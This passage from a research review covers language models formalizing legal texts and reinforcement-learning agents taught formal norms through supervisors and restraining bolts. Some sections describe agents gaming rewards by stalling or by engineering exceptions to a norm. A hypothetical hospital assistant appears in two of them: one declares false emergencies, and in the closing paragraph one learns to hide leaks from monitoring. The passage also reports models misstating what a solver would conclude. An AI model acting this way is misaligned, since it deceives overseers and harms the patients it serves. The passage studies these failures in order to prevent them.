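One disagreement concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data such as the shape of their faces. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering of "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". It is unclear whether the law enforcement exception applies to any biometric data or only to data that was lawfully acquired.

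In the story written for this case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces, and nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The formalizations by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow the system because it is for law enforcement. Those by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit it. The ninth model's formalization has no corresponding choice.

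Commentators disagree about this exception too. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. Their disagreement is much better evidence of ambiguity than the four-to-four split, because if every commentator had agreed, the same split would have meant that four models were wrong.

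Another disagreement looks more like a mistake. Under an EU directive, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. Maria, who is joining, has no chance to change it, and the gym can't prove that it negotiated the clause with her. Kimi's formalization counts a term as not negotiated only if the trader drafted it in advance and can't prove negotiation. The manager didn't draft the clause in advance, so Kimi's formalization classifies it as fair. Claude's and GLM's formalizations require only one of the two conditions, so they classify it as unfair.

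Vernie and Grabmair call Kimi's version an encoding error because the rule about proof protects consumers, and Kimi's version makes it an extra hurdle for them. This seems right, though the gym's lawyer could point out that the rule mentions only a "standard term", and the manager made this one up on the spot. The solver can find the case, but deciding whether it exposes an error or an ambiguity takes legal argument.

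### Assumptions that the text leaves out

Formalizers can also agree about what every word of a text means and still disagree about what follows from it. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this using an existing dataset that pairs passages from real confidentiality agreements with possible conclusions, and labels each conclusion as following from the passage, contradicting it or neither. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by a strict standard, under which a conclusion follows only if it must be true whenever the passage is true.

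They changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neither". For example, under one agreement, the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Most readers would probably conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this assumes that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

Two annotators gave the same label in 81% of cases. They disagreed mainly about whether a passage established a conclusion on its own or needed an extra assumption. Formalizers have to make the same decision, because a solver uses only the assumptions someone has written down. If one adds "the agreement states the purpose" and another doesn't, their formalizations will give different verdicts.

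Wang and colleagues also had five language models translate the passages and conclusions into logic. They ran a solver on the formulas and separately asked each model to report what the solver would conclude. All five models sometimes reported a definite result when the solver, given the same formulas, returned "neither". The rate was 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate was 28.6% when cases with unusable code were excluded.

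For all five models, the reported answers matched the human labels more often than the solver's answers did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's reported answers, for example, were 83.0% accurate, compared with 74.5% when the solver ran its formulas. But a hospital that installs the formulas will get the solver's answers, so anyone comparing formalizations has to run them.

### Models compared with experts

Another way to evaluate a formalization is to compare it with one an expert wrote. Horner and colleagues did this for the complaint-handling rules in an Australian telecommunications code, which they divided into 22 short passages. By their count, the expert version contains 52 rules. The best models reproduced 36 of these, or 69%, with the same conditions and conclusion. These models, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3, are now old.

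The models labelled every act correctly as obligatory, permitted or forbidden, but had more trouble using terms consistently. Where the expert always wrote "resolvable15Days", a model might write "resolveIn15Days" in one passage and "resolvedBy15Days" in the next. A program treats these as unrelated facts, so a conclusion that uses one term never triggers a rule that uses the other. In one passage, a company may close a complaint if it has complied with certain later clauses. The models created a suitable term for this compliance but never used it when they formalized those clauses, so the program could never establish that the company had complied.

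The expert version isn't a perfect standard either. Horner and colleagues counted 52 rules in the same part of the code where an earlier team had counted 36. The code also requires a company to explain its system of priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timeframes and to those who ask for urgent treatment, but the expert's rules cover only the first group. Some models included both groups, and the scoring counted the extra rules as mistakes.

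Horner and colleagues point out that every encoding is an interpretation, and that only a court can settle what a provision means, and it usually settles just the part in dispute. They left out priorities between rules, which rarely came up in this text but can be the hardest part of formalizing a law.

People agree much more when the question is simpler. In *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), three annotators classified 50 sentences from a university's policies as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Their agreement was 0.84, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A small language model, Mistral 7B, did worse on the full set of 443 rules and misclassified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. Part of the problem is that "may" can express either permission or possibility.

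The model then did much worse on leases, where permissions often take the form "the tenant shall be entitled to", apparently because it treated "shall" as marking an obligation. Kaewsawee and colleagues also looked for university rules too complex for first-order logic, which can express claims about all or some individuals but not about all properties. They found none, so the difficulty with these policies was in reading the sentences correctly.

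### Which norms the models get wrong

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the mistakes. One AI agent invented a situation covered by an article of the GDPR, formalized the relevant rule and listed the facts. Four other agents scored the situation, format, logic and law from 0 to 100, and a sample passed if its average was above 70. This is a weak test of legal accuracy, because a sample with zero for the law and full marks for everything else would still pass with an average of 75.

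Four hundred samples passed. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning chose 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed their work. Each person saw different samples, so the study can't measure how often they would have agreed. It also can't measure how common each mistake is, since the 120 weren't a random selection.

The agents did well when a right depended on a short list of conditions that a program can check one at a time. For example, people can take their data to a competing service if they request it, the data is about them, and the processing is automated and based on their consent or a contract.

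The formalizations did badly with exceptions that cover only one party. In one case, a manufacturer hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and details of their medication. The formalization treated all of this as a single activity, so the exception for the medical provider also covered the personnel department. Hospital software could have the same fault if it recorded that an emergency had unlocked a patient's record but not for whom, because the billing office could then read the record as well as the ambulance crew.

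Other formalizations required weighing competing interests where the law grants an absolute right, or missed violations that consist of failing to do something. Some did not distinguish having a right from being able to use it immediately. For example, a company may check a customer's identity before it hands over her data, but one formalization made the check a condition of her right, so she had no right to the data until the company had checked her identity.

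These formalizations were mostly logical and ran without errors, so the checking agents had passed them. Agents also sometimes reached an expected "no" by extracting no facts, which gives the right verdict for a reason unrelated to the law.

### Tax forms and known answers

US tax forms are much better suited to formalization because officials have already turned the statute into numbered boxes and instructions for ordinary taxpayers, and accountants can work out the right answer for a given person. In *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), language models turned 26 federal and state forms into programs, with one function for each box that needs a calculation.

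The researchers run the program on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, which is free tax software, and compare every box with the expected value. If a box is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that box. This repeats until every box matches or 20 rounds have passed. Then the researchers freeze the program and test it on returns that accountants wrote separately and that the model was never given. A return counts as correct only if every box is right.

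With OpenAI's GPT-6, this method got 100% of the unseen returns right for both 2024 and 2025. When GPT-6 filled in the 2025 returns without writing a program, it got 66% right, even with web search.

Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but only their 2024 percentages fit that number. The 2025 percentages for programs are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 returns, and those for models without programs are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50. The main comparison therefore seems to be between 40 out of 40 correct with a program and 33 out of 50 without one. If the 40 returns were among the 50, GPT-6 could have got at most 33 of them right without a program, or 82.5%, so writing a program still helped.

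On that reading, the numbers of correct 2025 returns out of 40 were:

| Model | First attempt | Self-debugging | Box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 15 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 38 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22 | 37 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In self-debugging, the model receives the results of running its program and can revise the program in any way. This worked better than repairing one box at a time for both Claude models and Kimi K3. Han and colleagues suggest that the Claude models' training has made them especially good at debugging whole programs.

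The 2024 results complicate this explanation. Self-debugging reduced Claude Opus 5.5's correct returns from 47 to 39 out of 51, and GPT-6's from 51 to 44, while box-by-box repair left both unchanged. But GPT-5.5 got 37 returns right with self-debugging and only 18 with box-by-box repair. Box-by-box repair had left a mistake in GPT-5.5's box for the tax refund, so every return with a refund was wrong even though 91% of all boxes were correct. Neither method is reliably better. GPT-6 needed little help from either, since its first attempt got every 2024 return right and only two 2025 returns wrong.

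A program can also score perfectly on 40 returns and still contain errors. If the returns were a random sample, a program that failed on 7% of all returns would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 40. Tax programs contain many branches, such as separate calculations for widowed taxpayers. The test returns used only about 73% of these branches, so a mistake in any of the others could not have affected the score.

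### When formalizers make the same mistake

Disagreement between two formalizations is useful because it gives a lawyer a specific case to think about, but agreement is harder to interpret. If two coders each have a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, and their mistakes are independent, both will make it only 1% of the time. But if the mistake comes from a misleading sentence that both of them read, they could both make it 10% of the time, and comparing their work would never reveal it. Language models may also share mistakes, because they read the same sentence and have learned from much of the same text.

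GLM and Kimi made a shared mistake of this kind in the gym case. They disagreed about whether the clause was unfair, but both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a term that nobody negotiated. According to Vernie and Grabmair, the directive gives it only as one case in which a term always counts as not negotiated. GLM reached the right verdict about Maria using a wrong rule. A solver that compares the two formalizations can't find this mistake, because it detects only differences between them.

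Some ways of increasing agreement also make shared mistakes more likely. When the copyright coders settled on a list of terms, their rules became much more alike, but any mistake in the list would then have affected all three encodings. Repairing programs until they match a set of answers has a similar risk. Han and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5's functions with the reference versions for 50 randomly chosen boxes. They proved that 43 pairs were equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven gave different results. Claude was wrong in six of these. In the seventh, the reference gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 stated in the instructions, and a model that matched the reference perfectly would have made the same mistake.

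The hospital could ask two programmers to formalize its rules and use a solver to compare the programs. Suppose one programmer treats a disclosure as proper if the patient consents afterwards, and the other doesn't. The solver will find this difference, and the hospital can decide which it meant. But if both programmers use one "emergency" flag for the whole building, the solver will report that their programs are equivalent. To catch this mistake, the hospital could have nurses decide a set of invented calls before they see what either program does. The set would have to include a call about one patient during another patient's emergency.

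## Artificial agents given formal norms

Once a hospital is satisfied with its formalization, it still has to get the assistant to follow the formal norms. Researchers have tried to get much simpler agents to follow such norms, mostly in computer games, where a program can count every breach. These agents use reinforcement learning, so they trade off following a norm against whatever else earns them points.

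### A vegan Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves Pac-Man through a maze to eat food pellets while avoiding ghosts. When Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 extra points each. In the "vegan" version, a norm forbids Pac-Man from eating any ghosts.

In 2021, Neufeld and three colleagues built a normative supervisor for agents like this. Before each move, it translates the norms and the state of the game into defeasible deontic logic, the logic used earlier for the hospital's three cases. A theorem prover derives which moves are forbidden, the supervisor removes them, and the agent chooses from the rest. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor allows the moves that break the fewest norms.

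In 2022, Neufeld stated the norm more abstractly. Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The theorem prover derived the ban on eating ghosts from these rules. Neufeld also tried a second way of using the prover, called norm-guided learning, which checks each move during training and penalizes the forbidden ones. On a grid of 15 squares with one ghost, 1,000 test games gave these results:

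| How the norm was applied | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone enforced the norm perfectly but made Pac-Man play far worse, because Pac-Man had learned to play without the norm. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that discovers a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back, although it could have planned another route. With both methods, Pac-Man ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it ran into the ghost at the moment it swallowed the power pellet.

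### The neglected backup duty

Norm-guided learning gives every forbidden move the same penalty, which causes trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. The problem shows up in another game, about a merchant who crosses a map, collecting wood and ore to sell at a market. On some squares, bandits attack. The merchant can then fight them off, hand over everything it is carrying or try to escape, which never works. It has two norms:

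1. It must not enter a dangerous square.
2. If bandits attack it on one, it must hand over its goods.

The only route to the market crosses a dangerous square. Entering that square breaks the first norm, so the merchant gets the same penalty whether it then fights or hands over the goods. It fights because fighting lets it keep the goods.

A later version of the method counts violations. Fighting breaks two norms and handing over the goods breaks one, so the merchant hands them over. On a different map, the merchant enters a dangerous square it could have avoided, because the other route leads through two other dangerous squares.

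### Why rewarding obedience backfires

The theorem prover can't represent time, so it can't handle a rule like "reach the market before sunset". Temporal logic can express such rules. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues used it in a method they named the restraining bolt, after a device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*. The agent gets extra reward whenever its run so far satisfies a temporal logic formula.

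In 2024, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, showed how this can go wrong. Suppose the merchant must not cut wood, and gets a bonus r for every step at which it has obeyed. It earns 50 points for each piece of wood or ore it extracts and 100 for each piece it sells, and the discount factor is 0.9. It is standing on a dangerous square and has three plans:

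- **Obey.** It collects only ore and takes it to the market.
- **Disobey.** It collects wood as well. This costs it one bonus but earns 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later.
- **Stall.** It stays where it is and makes 15 hopeless attempts to escape. It never cuts wood, so it collects the bonus each time, and loses 50 points at the end.

No value of the compliance bonus r makes obeying the merchant's best choice. Obeying beats disobeying only if r is more than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103, but it beats stalling only if r is less than about 60. A large bonus favors stalling because the merchant complies with the norm as long as it isn't cutting wood, so it earns the bonus even when it does nothing.

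### Normative restraining bolts

Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalize violations instead, in a version they call normative restraining bolts. It works as follows:

1. For each norm, the designer writes a formula that describes a violation. The formulas are in linear temporal logic, adapted to runs that end.
2. A program turns each formula into a small automaton, which follows the run and enters a final state when a violation occurs.
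3. The designer gives each norm a penalty, which the agent pays whenever the automaton enters its final state.
4. The agent learns from the game's rewards minus the penalties. It also sees the state of each automaton, since whether an action is a violation may depend on what happened earlier.
5. After each violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one.

The merchant's norms look like this:

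| Norm | Violation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Don't enter a dangerous square | eventually danger | 5 |
| If attacked there, hand over your goods | eventually ( danger and attacked and not unload ) | 120 |
| Don't cut wood | eventually ( tree and extract ) | 100 |
| After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | eventually ( home and ( not market until sunset ) ) | 50 |

A norm that doesn't apply now has no effect on the score, so stalling no longer pays.

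The method represents a permission as a bonus that cancels a penalty. Cutting wood is banned, but the merchant may do it if it isn't carrying any. It then loses 100 points for breaking the ban and gets 100 back. In the experiment it cut wood exactly once. This only works while the ban and the permission are both in force. If someone repealed the ban but left the permission in place, the merchant would earn 100 points for doing something that was merely allowed.

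### The merchant's two duties

With separate penalties, the merchant's choices at a dangerous square have these costs:

- 0 for staying out
- 5 for going in and handing over the goods
- 125 for going in and fighting

A single formula joining both norms would treat the last two as equally bad, as the hospital's joint specification did with admitted and hidden leaks. After 5,000 training games, the merchant followed the norms by handing over its goods on the first dangerous square, which it had to cross, and avoiding a second one even though the route through it had more to collect. The resetting matters because if the automaton stayed in its final state, a second violation would not register separately from the first, and the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second square.

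But a penalty is only a price, and the merchant will pay it if the violation is profitable enough. Suppose each item sells for 100 points, and ignore discounting and everything else that affects the score:

| Items carried | Hand them over | Fight and sell them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 100 − 125 = −25 |
| 2 | −5 | 200 − 125 = 75 |

A merchant with one item obeys the second norm, but a merchant with two items fights. The designer therefore has to know the most an agent could gain by violating the norm. This is easy to work out in a small game and much harder for an assistant that deals with the public.

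### Penalties computed from a ranking

A designer may find it easier to rank norms by importance than to set their penalties. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced a version in which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the penalties. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several rewards at once.) The ranking defines the target policy in stages. We first keep the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then keep those among them with the fewest expected violations of the second norm, and so on down the list, with the agent's own task last.

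The algorithm first finds every policy that would be optimal under some set of penalties. It then solves a linear program for the smallest penalties under which the target policy beats all the others. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under these penalties respects the ranking.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a weighted sum can't reproduce a strict priority, because they required the sum to rank all policies correctly. Here it only has to put the right policy at the top, in one known environment with a finite number of policies. The smallest nonzero difference in violations between policies is therefore a fixed positive number, so a large enough penalty can outweigh any gain from the extra violations.

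For the merchant's two duties, the algorithm computed penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, just over half of those chosen by hand. In another test, the merchant's highest-priority norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous squares. These norms conflict because the only road is dangerous. With the second norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until the game ended. With both, it crossed one dangerous square and avoided the next.

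The penalties in this test were 15.5 for the top norm and 57.5 for the lower one, so a larger penalty doesn't mean a more important norm. The merchant also earns points by selling at the market, so it presumably needs little extra encouragement to go there. If prices fell, someone would have to compute the penalties again.

The guarantee also has a loophole, because the agent minimizes the discounted number of violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation now counts as 1, while two violations, ten and twelve steps from now, together count as 0.35 + 0.28 = 0.63. An agent that follows the ranking perfectly would choose the two later violations over one now.

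Norms can change without retraining because the agent keeps a separate estimate of future violations for each norm and can ignore any that are suspended. When a permission to cut wood took effect only after 15 steps, the merchant passed the first tree and cut the second. Computing the penalties is slow, though. It took about two and a half hours for two norms even on this small map, and the number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states.

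### Neural networks and conflicting norms

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applied restraining bolts to agents that use neural networks, which can handle far more states. It also dropped the strict ranking of norms. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, because the risk of a collision is zero there and tiny on the road.

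They let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one. With two ranked norms, they give each policy a grade:

grade = share of maximum points + 10 × share of possible violations avoided (lower norm) + 100 × share of possible violations avoided (higher norm)

One percentage point on the higher norm therefore counts as much as ten on the lower one. The program tries 100 combinations of penalties, trains five agents with each and keeps the combination with the best average grade. There is no longer a proof that the result respects the ranking, and someone has to choose the factor of 10. When Neufeld and colleagues increased this factor, the agents obeyed the higher norm slightly more often and the lower norm much less.

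The agents played Pac-Man in a maze with two ghosts. One of the two learning algorithms gave these averages:

| Norms | Violations per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (3.64 ghosts eaten) | 85% | 1,498 |
| Never eat a ghost | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat a ghost before scoring 100 points; never eat a ghost | 0.04; 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| The same two, and give up a turn after eating a ghost | 0.03; 1.10; 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

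The two norms in the third row conflict, and the first ranks higher, so the best Pac-Man can do is eat only one ghost. It came close to that. The last row adds a contrary-to-duty obligation, which Pac-Man almost never broke. These results are impressive because standard deontic logic can't represent such norms consistently.

The other algorithm won slightly more often under the simple ban but failed when norms conflicted, winning only 18% of games and breaking the higher norm in 41%. The norms were the same, so a correct specification and suitable penalties don't guarantee that an agent will learn the right behaviour.

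When the agents learned from pictures of the maze instead of a list of facts about it, training failed on all the conflicting norms. These agents also broke a ban on eating any ghosts except blue ones about twice as often as agents that used the list, because blue and orange ghosts both turn very pale when scared.

### Norms as limits on a policy

An agent penalized for violating a norm can still gain more from the violation than it loses to the penalty. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) instead looks for the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy the norm. Its norms include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering the hazard first".

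They interpret these norms in a logic of what an agent "sees to it that" happens. An agent ought to see to it that the goal is reached if its best strategies, judged by expected value, would achieve it. Duties are derived from values, but the designer can write down a duty without specifying the values behind it.

The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. It then goes through the states one at a time and switches to a more rewarding action if the norm would still be likely enough to hold. Makarova and Abbas prove that it stops at a policy that no single allowed switch can improve. That policy may still be far from the best. In a robot model with only six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26, when the best was worth 79. Adding random switches helped, but for a harder norm, even with the best setting, the algorithm found the best policy in only 42 of 100 attempts.

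The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that every switch preserves the norm, but the algorithm as written checks the probability only from the state where it makes the switch. Suppose a robot reaches a junction with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into the hazard. From the junction, a safe road always leads to the goal, so the robot's overall probability of reaching the goal is 0.9. A more rewarding road succeeds with probability 0.85, which passes the check, but switching to it lowers the overall probability to 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which violates the norm. Recalculating the probability from the start before each switch would prevent this.

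### Escaping a norm

An agent can also satisfy every formula while defeating the purpose of the norm. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, dog adoptions rose around the world, partly because people with dogs were allowed out to walk them. Similarly, if Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost in self-defence whenever one is next to it, it has a reason to approach orange ghosts, since eating ghosts earns points.

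Unlike ordinary reward hacking, where the reward fails to measure what the designer wants, this problem can arise even when the exception is sensible, because the agent controls whether it applies.

To detect norm avoidance, Alcaraz first defines responsibility. An agent is responsible for the defeat of a norm if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than some other available action would have. The simplest remedy gives the agent three aims in strict order:

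1. Commit as few violations as possible.
2. Comply with norms that no longer apply because of something the agent itself did.
3. Earn as much reward as possible.

Suppose the hospital's assistant is rewarded for answering requests quickly and can declare an emergency itself. It might learn to declare one whenever a patient's consent is slow to arrive. The disclosure would then be permitted, and a monitor would report no breach. The second aim removes this incentive, because the assistant would have to keep the patient's record closed after declaring the emergency.

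The assistant would also have to keep the record closed in a real emergency, because correctly recording that the woman's brother has collapsed makes the exception more likely to apply than doing nothing would, and so the assistant counts as responsible. Alcaraz's full definition excuses an agent that had to defeat the norm to achieve another legitimate goal, but someone has to list the legitimate goals. The hospital could more easily let only nurses record emergencies.

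### From games to assistants

An assistant built on a language model acts on the hospital's computers through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function, such as opening a record or sending an email. Each call has an exact form, so a supervisor could check it before anything happens, much as the 2021 supervisor checks Pac-Man's moves. How well this works depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can the supervisor enforce it? |
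|---|---|
| Never delete the log | Yes, by blocking the call |
| Don't open a record before a nurse has confirmed who is asking | Yes, if it remembers earlier calls |
| Disclose without consent only in an emergency | Yes, if somebody else records the emergency |
| Tell the patient after a wrongful disclosure | Only indirectly, for example by refusing to close the case until the message is sent |
| Don't reveal a diagnosis through hints | No, since each reply may be harmless on its own |

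Blocking calls has the same drawback as in Pac-Man. An assistant that never learned the rules may get stuck partway through a plan that depends on a forbidden call.

Teaching the hospital's assistant the rules through penalties is much harder than teaching a Pac-Man agent. Training one of the agents from 2026 takes up to five hours on a single processor core, and the search for penalties trains 500 of them, so teaching at most three norms can take up to 2,500 hours of processor time. Nobody could afford to retrain a large language model 500 times. The hospital would also need a simulation that includes callers who might try to fool the assistant, whereas a Pac-Man agent trains in the same maze where it is tested.

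The games also supply every input predicate. A program detects without error whether the merchant is on a dangerous square and whether Pac-Man has just eaten a ghost, and passes the result to the automaton. Neufeld and colleagues expect that errors in these labels would lead to missed or undeserved penalties and make the learned behaviour worse.

Missed penalties could train an agent to violate a contrary-to-duty obligation. Suppose the hospital penalizes wrongful disclosures but usually learns of one only when the assistant tells the patient. The assistant is then penalized if it leaks a record and tells the patient, but usually not if it leaks one and stays quiet, because the automaton for the duty to tell never registers that the duty applied. Training would teach the assistant to hide its leaks even if the formulas were exactly right.
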